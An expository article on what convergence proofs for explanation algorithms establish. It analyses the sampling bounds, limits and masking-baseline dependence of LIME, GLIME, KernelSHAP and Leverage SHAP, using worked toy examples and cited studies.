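# Convergence guarantees for explanation algorithms: what a proof of convergence does and does not establish

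## What it means for an explanation procedure to converge

An explanation algorithm takes a machine-learning model, usually together with one input, and returns a description of why the model behaves as it does. Some explanation algorithms come with a convergence guarantee, which is a theorem that the algorithm's output approaches a fixed value or set as some quantity grows. That quantity may be the number of samples, optimisation steps or rounds of exchange with a user, or the amount of data. The guarantee addresses the practical complaint that two runs on the same decision can produce different explanations, which happens because many explanation algorithms draw random samples.

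Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, work with a vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Given a certain brain scan, the model outputs "tumor", and a doctor may want to know which parts of the scan produced that output. The usual answer is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature (here, each patch) a number for its contribution to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, lists other kinds of explanation: by example, by rule, by concept and by counterfactual (a changed input that would have led to a different output).

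LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, estimate how much each feature matters by hiding some of the input's features, running the model on these perturbed samples, and measuring how the output changes. Because the samples are chosen at random, the scores can vary widely between runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) reports the results of running each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave practically identical scores every time. LIME's scores varied enough to make more of its feature ranking unreliable than SHAP's. The paper adds that increasing the number of samples would eventually remove the variation, which is the kind of claim a convergence guarantee makes precise.

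### The parts of a convergence guarantee

To understand a convergence theorem for an explanation procedure, a reader needs to know which quantity grows, what value the procedure actually approaches (the limit), in what sense it approaches that value, at what rate, and under what assumptions.

All five appear in *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), which presents a method for making a randomised explanation algorithm more stable. The method draws N explanations of the same input, drops the extreme scores for each feature and averages the rest. The quantity that grows is N, and the limit is the median of the distribution from which the scores are drawn. The variance of the result shrinks to zero at least as fast as 1/N, provided the probability density of the scores is positive at the median. The paper says the shrinking variance "suggests the correctness" of the method. This claims too much,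 because if the underlying algorithm produces poor explanations, the method will approach their median at the same rate.

Theorems about explanation algorithms use different definitions of convergence. Convergence in probability means that, for any margin of error, the probability that the estimate misses the limit by more than that margin falls to zero. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) proves this for Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP as the number of perturbed samples grows. Almost sure convergence is stronger, and means that the estimates from a single endless run settle on the limit with probability 1. Convergence in probability still allows a run to keep straying from the limit, though ever more rarely. Averages of independent samples normally converge in both senses, so the difference seldom matters to users of sampling methods.

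Optimisers need a different notion of convergence because they search for an explanation instead of averaging samples. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) looks for counterfactuals for graph neural networks, whose inputs consist of nodes and the links between them. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the graph to lower a loss function. If the loss is smooth enough and the steps are small enough, the adjustments shrink to zero, and any point on which they settle is stationary, meaning that the slope of the loss gives no direction for improvement. A stationary point may be the best counterfactual available, a mediocre one at a local minimum, or a saddle point, from which the loss can still be lowered. The same limitation applies to *FCx* (2026), which trains a neural network to generate counterfactuals. Its loss is not convex, so the optimiser can reach a stationary point, but the paper does not guarantee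 that it will find the global optimum.

A convergence guarantee needs a rate to be practical, because without one a user cannot tell whether a hundred samples are enough or a billion. The most practical form is a finite-sample bound, which gives a number of samples that suffices for a given error with a given probability.

Authors also use "convergence" for things that carry no guarantee. In *Counterfactual Training* (2026), it refers to a stopping rule under which a search has converged when it has taken a fixed number of steps or, as its authors prefer, when the model's probability for the desired class passes a threshold. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) reports that its attributions were "well-converged" after 100 to 200 background samples, based on their distance from the attributions computed with all 1,000 samples of a synthetic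 dataset. This check gave the authors a sensible setting for their experiments, but it does not guarantee that the same setting will work on another dataset.

The convergence of an explanation is easy to confuse with convergence in training, when a model's loss stops falling as the developer adjusts its parameters. An explanation algorithm can converge even on a half-trained model. The two kinds of convergence are sometimes related, however. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) argues that if two tree-based models approach the same prediction function as their training data grow, their SHAP attributions must also approach each other, because those attributions depend only on the mapping from inputs to outputs and on the distribution of the inputs. This argument requires the two functions to become the same, which similar accuracy does not guarantee. The paper mainly studies accurate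 models whose attributions disagree.

Convergence is different from agreement between explanation methods. LIME and SHAP may each converge, but to different answers. They may also nearly agree and still differ in quality. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows an image for which the two methods select largely the same patches, but the model's prediction is more likely to stay the same when a few patches are added to SHAP's selection than when they are added to LIME's.

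### A masking experiment

A toy model can illustrate the parts of a convergence guarantee. The model adds up the brightness of three patches of a scan and outputs "tumor" when the sum is at least 7. For a scan with patches of brightness 6, 4 and 2, the sum is 12, so the output is "tumor". We want to measure how much that decision depends on the first patch.

One procedure estimates how often masking patch 1 changes the model's decision when other patches may be masked too. Each run masks patches 2 and 3 independently, each with probability 1/2. It then computes the model's decision twice, once with patch 1 visible and once with patch 1 masked. The run scores 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. The estimate is the average score over n runs.

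Masking a patch means replacing its value with another. Suppose the replacement is the patch's average brightness over a large collection of scans, and these averages are 2, 3 and 1. The second column of the table gives the sum before and after masking patch 1 in each of the four equally likely cases. The third column does the same with zero as the replacement.

| Other patches left visible | Masking with averages | Masking with zeros |
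|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 → 8, no change | 12 → 6, decision changes |
| Only patch 2 | 11 → 7, no change | 10 → 4, decision changes |
| Only patch 3 | 11 → 7, no change | 8 → 2, decision changes |
| Neither | 10 → 6, decision changes | 6 → 0, no change |

With averages, the decision changes in one case out of four, so the true rate is 0.25. With only four cases, we can list them all instead of sampling. Real inputs have too many cases to list. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches, so for any one patch there are 2^195 ways of masking or showing the other 195.

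How many runs does the estimate need? Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, gives an answer for any average of independent scores between 0 and 1. Write p for the true rate and p̂ for the estimate after n runs. Then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Here ε is the error one is willing to accept. To keep the probability of a larger error below some δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

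n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.1. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 2.996, and dividing by 0.02 gives 149.8, so 150 runs are enough. At the same confidence, an error of 0.05 takes 600 runs, and an error of 0.01 takes almost 15,000. Raising the confidence to 99% while keeping the error at 0.1 has a much smaller effect, increasing the number of runs from 150 to 265.

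The formula doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of patches, which makes it attractive for large networks. Jin and colleagues use this bound. In one of their examples, an image of a loggerhead sea turtle, LIME selects patches that preserve the model's prediction, but adding three more changes it to "coral reef". Their algorithm samples such additions at random to estimate how often the prediction stays the same, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to set the number of samples.

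### The limit and the target

If we mask with zeros instead of averages, the runs are still independent and the scores still lie between 0 and 1, so 150 runs again give an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence. But the decision now changes in three cases out of four, so the estimate converges to 0.75 instead of 0.25. More runs will only make the difference between the two numbers clearer.

Whether averages or zeros are right depends on the target, the fact about the model that the explanation should report. If the doctor wants to know whether the output would have changed had this patch looked as it does in a typical scan, averages are right. If she wants to know what the model does when the patch is black, zeros are right. If she asks only how much the model "relies on" the patch, she has not yet chosen a target, and she cannot get one from a theorem about sampling.

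Statisticians have long distinguished the target from the estimator and the algorithm, a distinction that *The Statistical Compass* (2026) emphasises. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use "estimand" for a quantity that would answer the question of interest if someone could compute it exactly, and "estimator" for the procedure that approximates it from data. In those terms, a convergence proof establishes what the estimator converges to, but showing that this limit is the estimand takes a separate argument. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) makes the same point about tracing a model's outputs back to its training data, where practical calculations can track a different quantity from the one that people took them to measure. Defining the question first can also help in practice. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues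 (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found that once a task has a concrete definition, simply running the model many times can outperform more complex attribution methods.

The limit can differ from the target in real models as well as toy ones. When Sridhar and colleagues blacked out patches of a brain scan that had nothing to do with the tumor, the model's output flipped to "healthy", although the tumor was still in view. Images masked in this way often differ as a whole from a model's training data, and here the masking pushed the outputs towards one class. The skew persisted even when the team avoided masking the central patches, where a tumor was most likely to be. An attribution method that samples such images will converge, but its limit will partly reflect the model's reaction to black squares. No replacement for black is obviously neutral. *On the notion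 of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) tried the mean brightness of the image, the midpoint between its brightest and darkest pixels, and the average of healthy training scans. The results of its masking tests varied with the choice.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a remedy with its own convergence theorem. They leave the model unchanged and fit a small linear correction to its output scores, so that its prediction on a masked image matches its prediction on the intact one. The loss for this correction is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one, and they claim that the result is therefore reproducible and its quality assured. The claim about quality holds within its stated scope, the best linear correction for the given data, but reproducibility is somewhat too strong a claim because a convex loss can have several global minima. On the brain scans,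 LIME and SHAP identified important patches more accurately after the correction, which is good evidence that it helps. However, the attributions now describe the corrected model, while a doctor whose hospital runs the original needs explanations of a slightly different model.

### Settling, faithfulness and usefulness

Someone who offers an explanation algorithm may be making any of three claims. The first is that the procedure converges, which a convergence guarantee can prove.

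The second is that the result is faithful. Faithfulness, which some authors call "accuracy" or "fidelity", is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) warns that people can find an explanation perfectly understandable even when it misdescribes the model, and shows experimentally that common tests of faithfulness themselves depend on the replacement value.

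The third claim is that the result is useful. An explanation is useful to the extent that it improves what a person can predict, decide or detect, which depends on the person and the task as well as on the model. In *Statistics and explainability*, Ghidini (2024) argues for convergence results as a foundation for trust, but leaves usefulness as a separate and harder matter.

An explanation can be settled, faithful or useful without having either of the other two properties. Three hypothetical displays next to the doctor's brain scan illustrate this. The first gives every patch a fixed score from a list written in advance, regardless of the scan or the model. Its scores have settled, but they are neither faithful nor useful. Conti and colleagues make the same point about their own measure of stability, which gives its highest value to scores that converge to arbitrary, distinct constants.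 The second display picks one masking pattern at random each time and correctly reports the model's output for it. Every report is true of the model, but the next one will be different, and a single pattern out of 2^195 gives the doctor almost no information. The third display circles a few random regions for her to check again. The circles move on every run and have no connection to the model, but the display is useful if doctors catch more tumors on the second look.

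## LIME: a proof that the coefficients settle, and what they settle on

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a feature attribution method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. Mathematicians have since proved that its scores converge and derived formulas for the values they converge to. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) does this for tables of numbers, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) for text, and *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) for images.

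### How LIME computes its coefficients

LIME rests on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply around a single input, so that a simple model fitted there can stand in for it. For an image, it works as follows:

1. LIME divides the image into d superpixels, which are patches of similar colour.
2. It creates n perturbed samples. Each superpixel stays visible with probability 1/2. Otherwise LIME paints it over, by default with the superpixel's own average colour.
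3. It runs the model on every sample and records the output, such as the probability of "tumor".
4. It gives each sample a weight, which is higher the more the sample resembles the original.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which superpixels are visible. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

The user usually sees the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

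The weight of a sample in which a fraction t of the superpixels is hidden is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)).

The expression 1 − √(1 − t) is the cosine distance between the sample and the original, which depends on the angle between their lists of visible superpixels. The bandwidth ν sets how fast the weight falls as more superpixels are hidden. At the default of ν = 0.25, the weight is about 0.50 for a sample with half its superpixels hidden and about 0.0003 for one with all of them hidden.

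For the linear fit, write zᵢ for the list of ones and zeros that records which superpixels are visible in sample i, and yᵢ for the model's output. LIME chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖².

The last term is the regularisation. It pulls the coefficients towards zero, with a strength of λ = 1 by default.

For text, the features are the distinct words of a document. LIME picks a random number of them and deletes every occurrence of each. For tabular data, it divides each feature's range into bins, by default four that each hold a quarter of the training data. To make a sample, it picks a random bin for each feature and a random value inside that bin. A feature counts as "visible" if its value lands in the same bin as the original value. The explanation therefore assigns a coefficient to a range, such as "age between 30 and 45", rather than to the exact value.

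### What the theorems prove

The three theorems have the same form. They fix the input, the model and LIME's settings, and assume that the model's outputs are bounded, as probabilities are. They also set λ to zero. Under these conditions there is a fixed list of coefficients, β*, such that

P(‖β̂ − β*‖ ≥ ε) ≤ η

whenever the number of samples n is above a stated size. Here β̂ is the list that LIME returns, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared errors, so the bound covers all the coefficients at once. This is convergence in probability with a finite-sample bound.

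The proof uses the exact solution of a linear fit without regularisation, β̂ = Σ̂⁻¹Γ̂. The matrix Σ̂ holds weighted averages of how often pairs of features are visible together, and the vector Γ̂ holds weighted averages of the model's output when each feature is visible. Both are averages over independent samples, so they approach their expected values by the law of large numbers. The expected matrix doesn't depend on the model, and Garreau and his co-authors inverted it by hand, which gave them an explicit formula for β*.

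The theorems leave out two parts of the real software. The first is regularisation, which mostly has little effect. With thousands of samples of ordinary weight, a penalty of λ = 1 is negligible. Garreau and von Luxburg saw no effect from it in 100 runs with 5,000 samples each, although a penalty of 1,000 visibly shrank the coefficients. If λ stays at 1 as the number of samples grows, its influence vanishes, so it cannot change the limit, but it can delay convergence when the weights are tiny.

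The theorems also omit feature selection, an optional step in which LIME picks a few features before the final fit. Even without this step, a bound on the error of the coefficients does not guarantee that LIME highlights the same five superpixels in every run. If the fifth and sixth coefficients differ by less than the error, they can swap places.

The tabular theorem also requires the input to lie within the range of the data used to make the bins. It therefore doesn't apply to an applicant whose income is higher than any in the training data, though such unusual cases may be among those people most want explained.

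### How many samples the theorems call for

The table gives the software defaults that the three papers report and the main factors in each bound. The tabular bound also grows with the eighth power of the number of bins.

| | Tabular data | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| What d counts | Features | Distinct words | Superpixels |
| Default bandwidth ν | √(0.75d) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Default number of samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
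| Sufficient sample size grows with | d⁷ · e^(2/ν²) | d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) | d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) |
| Exponential factor at the default bandwidth | 1.3 (for d = 10) | 3 × 10⁶⁹ | 6 × 10²⁷ |

For an image model that outputs a probability, the bound with its constants is

n ≥ 2²¹ · d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · ln(8d/η) / ε².

The photographs that Garreau and Mardaoui tested had about 60 superpixels on average. With 60 superpixels, the bound is about 3 × 10⁴⁹ samples for an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, while the software draws 1,000. The masking experiment above needed 150 runs for the same error and confidence, though it estimated a single number instead of 61 coefficients.

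Even without the exponential factor, the image bound would be about 5 × 10²¹ samples. For tabular data, where the default bandwidth makes that factor harmless, a model with ten features and outputs between 0 and 1 has a bound of about 10²⁰ samples. At a million model runs per second, that would take more than four million years. Garreau and von Luxburg call their theorem "quite satisfactory" for studying LIME in normal use. This is fair if the purpose is to identify the limit, but the theorem doesn't help anyone choose a sample size.

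However, these bounds are sufficient, not necessary. They prove that 10⁴⁹ samples are enough but leave open whether 1,000 would be. The proof for images has a lot of slack. To ensure that the matrix Σ̂ can be safely inverted, it allows every sample's weight to be as low as that of a sample with everything hidden, which is 0.0003 at the default bandwidth. That worst-case weight enters the bound to the eighth power, which produces the factor of 6 × 10²⁷. A typical sample has about half its superpixels hidden and a weight of 0.50, which, raised to the same power, would contribute a factor of only about 240.

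One has to run LIME repeatedly to find out how stable it is at ordinary sample sizes. Mardaoui and Garreau ran it 100 times at the default settings on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, using a small decision tree that outputs 1 if the review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". The coefficients clustered around the values the formula predicts, with 5,000 samples instead of 10⁶⁹. Similar experiments with linear models of 10 and 20 tabular features also matched the predicted values. These results are good reasons to trust LIME's stability on small, simple models, but they don't show that it is stable on large networks. Conti and colleagues also found that LIME's scores varied considerably between runs on some tabular datasets.

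### GLIME's faster sampling

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace LIME's instability to its weights. If most samples have weights near zero, the regularisation dominates the fit and the few samples that happen to have large weights determine the result. Their remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the weights into the sampling. It hides superpixels less often than LIME does, so every sample can count equally, and the coefficients still converge to the same limit.

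Tan and colleagues prove a bound for each method. For LIME, the sufficient number of samples grows with d⁹ · 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²), where σ is their bandwidth. For GLIME-Binomial, it grows with d⁵ · e^(4/σ²). With 60 superpixels and σ = 0.25, the first expression is about 10²¹⁶ and the second about 5 × 10³⁶, which is still far too large to use. The theorems don't establish the paper's conclusion that LIME needs exponentially more samples than GLIME-Binomial, because both bounds give only sufficient numbers of samples, and the bound for LIME could be looser.

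The measurements are better evidence. Tan and colleagues explained 100 photographs with ten random seeds each and compared the top 20 superpixels between runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. At σ = 0.25, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs shared about 11 of their top 20 superpixels. GLIME-Binomial was stable after 200 to 400 samples. Removing the weights from LIME made it more stable at small bandwidths, while removing the regularisation helped only a little.

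These results may not apply to LIME as the other papers describe it. Tan and colleagues define the weight of a sample with s hidden superpixels as exp(−s/σ²), which uses Euclidean distance instead of cosine distance. At σ = 0.25, hiding one superpixel reduces the weight to about one ten-millionth, and hiding 10 out of 20 reduces it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. Under the formula that Garreau and Mardaoui report, the sample with 10 out of 20 hidden has a weight of 0.50 at the same bandwidth, which both papers give as the default for images. At σ = 5, most weights in Tan and colleagues' setting are around 0.45, and LIME converged faster. LIME with cosine weights may therefore be much more stable than their headline result suggests.

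GLIME-Binomial's stability at σ = 0.25 may also result from almost never hiding a superpixel. Under its sampling formula, each superpixel is hidden with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/σ²)), or about once in nine million draws. If the experiment followed the formula, a run of 400 samples on an image with 60 superpixels would have a 99.7% chance of never hiding anything. Such a run would be perfectly stable because the model would receive the same unaltered image 400 times. The comparison with LIME is more informative at larger bandwidths, where GLIME-Binomial regularly hides superpixels and still needed fewer samples.

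Another variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of hiding parts of it, so it needs no replacement colour and its samples stay closer to the original. This changes both how fast the coefficients converge and what they converge to, so its explanations measure something different from LIME's.

### What the coefficients converge to

The formula for β* is complicated at ordinary bandwidths but becomes simple when ν is very large and all samples count equally. For images, a superpixel's coefficient is then the model's average output when that superpixel is visible minus its average output when the superpixel is hidden. Both averages run over all the ways of hiding the other superpixels.

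In the toy model from the masking experiment, this gives patch 1 the same values as before, 0.25 with averages and 0.75 with zeros. LIME's limit also depends on the bandwidth. At ν = 0.25, the coefficient with averages falls from 0.25 to about 0.0004, because the model's decision changes only when all three patches are masked and LIME gives that sample almost no weight. All three patches then have coefficients close to zero, though together they determine the decision.

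The bandwidth can reverse a coefficient's sign. In an experiment by Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, a range that includes the default. Whether the word appeared to count for or against the prediction therefore depended on the bandwidth. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same kind of reversal for a model trained on a wine dataset.

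Such a reversal is not necessarily an error. A small bandwidth describes what the model does when few words are missing, while a large one also covers heavily cut versions of the text, and a word can lower the output in the first case but raise it in the second. But someone who asks whether "came" helped or hurt the prediction has not specified a bandwidth, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose one. For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large bandwidths, partly because every coefficient shrinks to zero as the bandwidth does.

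### Where LIME gets simple models right

A natural test for an explanation algorithm is to run it on a model that people already understand. Garreau and von Luxburg argue that a method should pass such tests before anyone trusts it on a deep network, and LIME passes several of them.

LIME's clearest successes are with linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed number and add up the results. For text, LIME's coefficient for a word converges to approximately 1.36 times the model's own coefficient for that word, times the word's TF-IDF score in the document, which is high for words that are frequent there but rare elsewhere. Because 1.36 is the same for every word, LIME ranks the words correctly. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth, but the result also matched 100 runs at the default bandwidth.

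For tabular data, the limit for each feature is proportional to the model's coefficient, and features the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero. The limits are also additive, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. This helps with random forests, for example, which average the outputs of many decision trees.

Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel and LIME masks with black, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, which is correct. If the shape crosses p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1). Garreau and Mardaoui describe this as dividing the importance evenly. That works for two superpixels, which get one half each, but five get 1/16 each, for a total of only 5/16, even though hiding any one of them would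 switch the detector off. The coefficients also depend on where LIME draws the borders between superpixels, since even a sliver of the shape in a second superpixel halves the first one's coefficient.

### Where LIME misses what matters

For a linear image model, the limit for superpixel j is

βⱼ* = Σ λᵤ (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ),

where the sum runs over the superpixel's pixels, λᵤ is the model's coefficient for pixel u, ξᵤ is the pixel's brightness, and ξ̄ᵤ is the brightness of its replacement. If a superpixel has a uniform colour, then painting it with its average colour changes nothing. Its coefficient is zero, however much the model relies on it.

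The default setting fails even more completely for a model that adds up the brightness of all the pixels, so that every λᵤ is 1. Within each superpixel, the differences between the pixels and their average sum to zero, so LIME gives every superpixel in every image a coefficient of zero, although each pixel affects the output. With black as the replacement, each coefficient would be the superpixel's total brightness, which is sensible.

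The number of bins can have a similar effect in tabular data. Garreau and von Luxburg fitted LIME's bins to data spread evenly between −10 and 10, then used LIME to explain a linear model with ten features at a central point. The coefficients were clearly nonzero with four bins per feature, but all were close to zero with five.

This follows from the formula, which multiplies the model's coefficient for a feature by the difference between the average value in the input's bin and the average of the other bins' averages. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. An input near zero falls in the middle bin, where the average is 0, and the average of the other four is also 0, so the multiplier is 0. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An input of 0.1 falls in the third bin, and its multiplier is about 3.3.

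Garreau and von Luxburg consider the disappearing coefficients a fault, because a change of bins should not erase a feature that the model uses. A coefficient of zero is wrong if the user wants to know whether the output depends on the feature, but it is a reasonable answer for a value in the middle of the range if she wants to know how far that value moves the output from its average.

With four bins, an input of −0.1 falls in the second bin, where the multiplier is −3.3 instead of 3.3, so two applicants with almost identical data and outputs would receive explanations with opposite signs. Everyone within the same combination of bins gets the same explanation, even if the model treats them differently. Convergence makes LIME stable across random seeds, but taking more samples does not fix its instability across inputs here.

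Tabular LIME also draws each feature independently, even when the features are strongly correlated in the data, so its coefficients describe how the model responds to partly artificial inputs. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. A theorem about the limit of LIME's coefficients does not support that reading, because the limit is a property of the model and of LIME's settings.

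### The case for explicit limits

The formulas for the limit exposed most of these faults, which is a strong argument for this kind of theory. If a user runs LIME once and sees a coefficient of zero, she can't tell whether the model ignores the feature, the sample was too small or the bins cancelled out. Repeating the run would rule out sampling error but not the other two. With the formula, she can identify the cancellation and predict when it will happen again.

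Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, show that such a formula can also help to compare explanation methods. They studied a text classifier with a single layer of attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different words. People often read the attention weights as an explanation of the output. Lopardo and colleagues used the formula for text to express LIME's coefficients in terms of the classifier's parameters, and so to show exactly how these coefficients differ from attention weights. In one example, a sentiment classifier's average attention was highest for the word "popular", while LIME gave "questionable" a large negative coefficient. They conclude that LIME and gradient methods capture more useful information than attention weights.

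These results are useful mainly because they identify the limit. The finite-sample bounds add much less, because the law of large numbers is enough to show that LIME approaches β*, and experiments show how close it gets with a few thousand samples.

The formulas are also most informative for simple models. Garreau and Mardaoui tested how far the linear case extends by replacing real image networks with linear approximations and applying their formula. For a network with one hidden layer, the formula's top five superpixels almost always matched LIME's, with a Jaccard index of 0.99. For InceptionV3, which has 159 layers, the index was 0.35. That is well above the 0.05 expected by chance, but it means only two or three of the five superpixels matched. The exact formula for β* still holds for such a network, but it contains averages of the network's output over all 2^d ways of hiding superpixels.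 Computing those averages exactly is infeasible for 60 superpixels, so the practical option is to estimate them from random samples, as LIME already does.

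## Shapley values: fast estimators and a disputed target

Shapley values, like LIME's coefficients, are feature attributions that average a model's output over many ways of hiding features. Lloyd Shapley defined them in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized them in machine learning in 2017 with SHAP. The theory of how quickly sampling converges is much more advanced for Shapley values than for LIME, and some recent bounds require a practical number of model runs. Researchers still disagree about what the values should measure.

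### The definition and its cost

The definition starts from a value function v, which gives a number v(S) for every set S of features. Usually v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are visible. Suppose the features appear one at a time in a random order. Each changes v by some amount when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. For d features, this equals

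φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S.

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only attribution with these four properties. A feature that never changes v gets zero. Two features that always make the same difference get the same value. If v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values under the two functions. The values of all features add up to the difference between v with everything visible and v with everything hidden.

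In the toy model of the brain scan, let v be 1 when the output is "tumor" and 0 otherwise. If we mask with average brightness, v is 0 only when all three patches are hidden. Whichever patch appears first raises v from 0 to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. In this case, LIME at its default bandwidth gave all three patches coefficients close to zero. The Shapley values cannot all be close to zero because they have to add up to 1. If we mask with zeros, the model outputs "tumor" only when patch 1 and at least one other patch are visible. Patch 1 completes such a combination in four of the six possible orders, and patches 2 and 3 in one each, so the values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

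An exact calculation needs v for every set of features. That takes eight model runs for three patches, but 2^196, or about 10⁵⁹, for 196 patches. Some simple kinds of model have faster exact methods, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees. For a neural network, the usual option is to sample.

### KernelSHAP as a regression

Lundberg and Lee's sampling method, KernelSHAP, relies on the fact that Shapley values are the solution of a regression. The regression looks for the coefficients β that minimise

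Σ w(S) · (v(∅) + Σ βᵢ − v(S))²,

where the inner sum covers the features in S and the outer sum covers every set except the empty and the full one. The coefficients must also add up to the difference between v for the full set and v for the empty set. A set of s features has the weight w(S) = 1 / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]. KernelSHAP draws a random sample of sets, with probabilities proportional to these weights, and solves the regression for that sample. This resembles LIME with different weights and an added constraint, and those differences give the two methods different limits.

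Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that KernelSHAP's estimates converge almost surely to the Shapley values if v is bounded. They could not prove a rate because the solution multiplies the inverse of a random matrix by a random vector, and the product is hard to analyse. The matrix records how often pairs of features are visible together, which depends only on the sampling scheme, so they designed a variant, unbiased KernelSHAP, that uses the exact matrix instead of an estimate. The central limit theorem implies that this variant's variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many samples, as in the masking experiment.

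For the original KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee only observed this rate in experiments. *Shapley Values* (2025) has since used standard theory for this type of estimator to derive a normal limit, and checked the result on a four-feature game whose exact values are easy to compute.

Unbiased KernelSHAP, the variant with the proven rate, needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy on four datasets. One reason is that the original finds the exact answer for an additive v once it has sampled enough different sets, while the unbiased variant keeps fluctuating. Covert and Lee therefore recommended the original, which they made about nine times faster on average by also running the model on the complement of each sampled set.

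Their paper also gives a stopping rule. Sampling ends when the largest standard deviation among the estimates falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest estimates. Because the variance falls as 1/n, users can forecast when that will happen. If the largest standard deviation is 5% of the gap after 1,000 samples, reaching 1% will take about 25,000.

This rule is more practical than the LIME bounds because it uses the variance for the actual model and input instead of a worst case. But it relies on an estimated variance, so it is not a finite-sample bound. It also works badly when all the features matter equally. In the toy model with averages, every patch has a value of 1/3, so the true gap is zero. Any gap between the estimates comes from sampling error and shrinks as fast as the standard deviation, so the rule may never trigger, however accurate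 the estimates are.

### What leverage-score sampling guarantees

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities were a heuristic choice. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replaced them with probabilities based on leverage scores, which measure how much each observation can influence a regression. They proved that the score of a set S is 1/C(d, |S|), which avoids the normally infeasible task of computing scores for 2^d sets directly. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size between 1 and d − 1 uniformly at random, then picks a random set of that size. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large sizes more often than middle ones. With 60 features, it draws sets of size 1 about 15 times as often as sets of size 30.

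The main theorem concerns the regression's misfit, meaning the weighted sum of squares that the regression minimises. Up to a constant factor, Leverage SHAP needs

d · log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

model runs to return estimates φ̃ that satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

misfit(φ̃) ≤ (1 + ε) · misfit(φ).

The number of runs grows nearly linearly with the number of features d, rather than as 2^d. But the theorem doesn't directly bound the distance between φ̃ and the true values φ, because a list of values can have almost the lowest possible misfit and still be some distance from the best list.

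In this regression the two quantities have a simple relationship. The true values minimise the misfit, and any other list with the same total has a misfit that is larger by exactly ‖φ̃ − φ‖²/d. The theorem therefore implies that

‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ d · ε · misfit(φ).

In the toy model with zeros, the misfit of the true values is 1/9. For ε = 0.1, the squared error can be as large as 3 × 0.1 × 1/9, or about 0.033. The combined error can then reach about 0.18, which is more than the values of patches 2 and 3 (0.17 each). A 10% tolerance in the regression objective can therefore allow much larger relative errors in individual scores.

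Musco and Witter express the same result as ‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ εγ‖φ‖², where γ is the ratio between the part of v that an additive model misses and the part that the differences between the Shapley values capture. γ is zero for an additive v and grows as interactions between features become more important. In their experiments, the errors of all the regression-based methods grew with γ, so the dependence is not a by-product of the proof. Some dependence of this kind is hard to avoid, because estimating Shapley values to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard in general.

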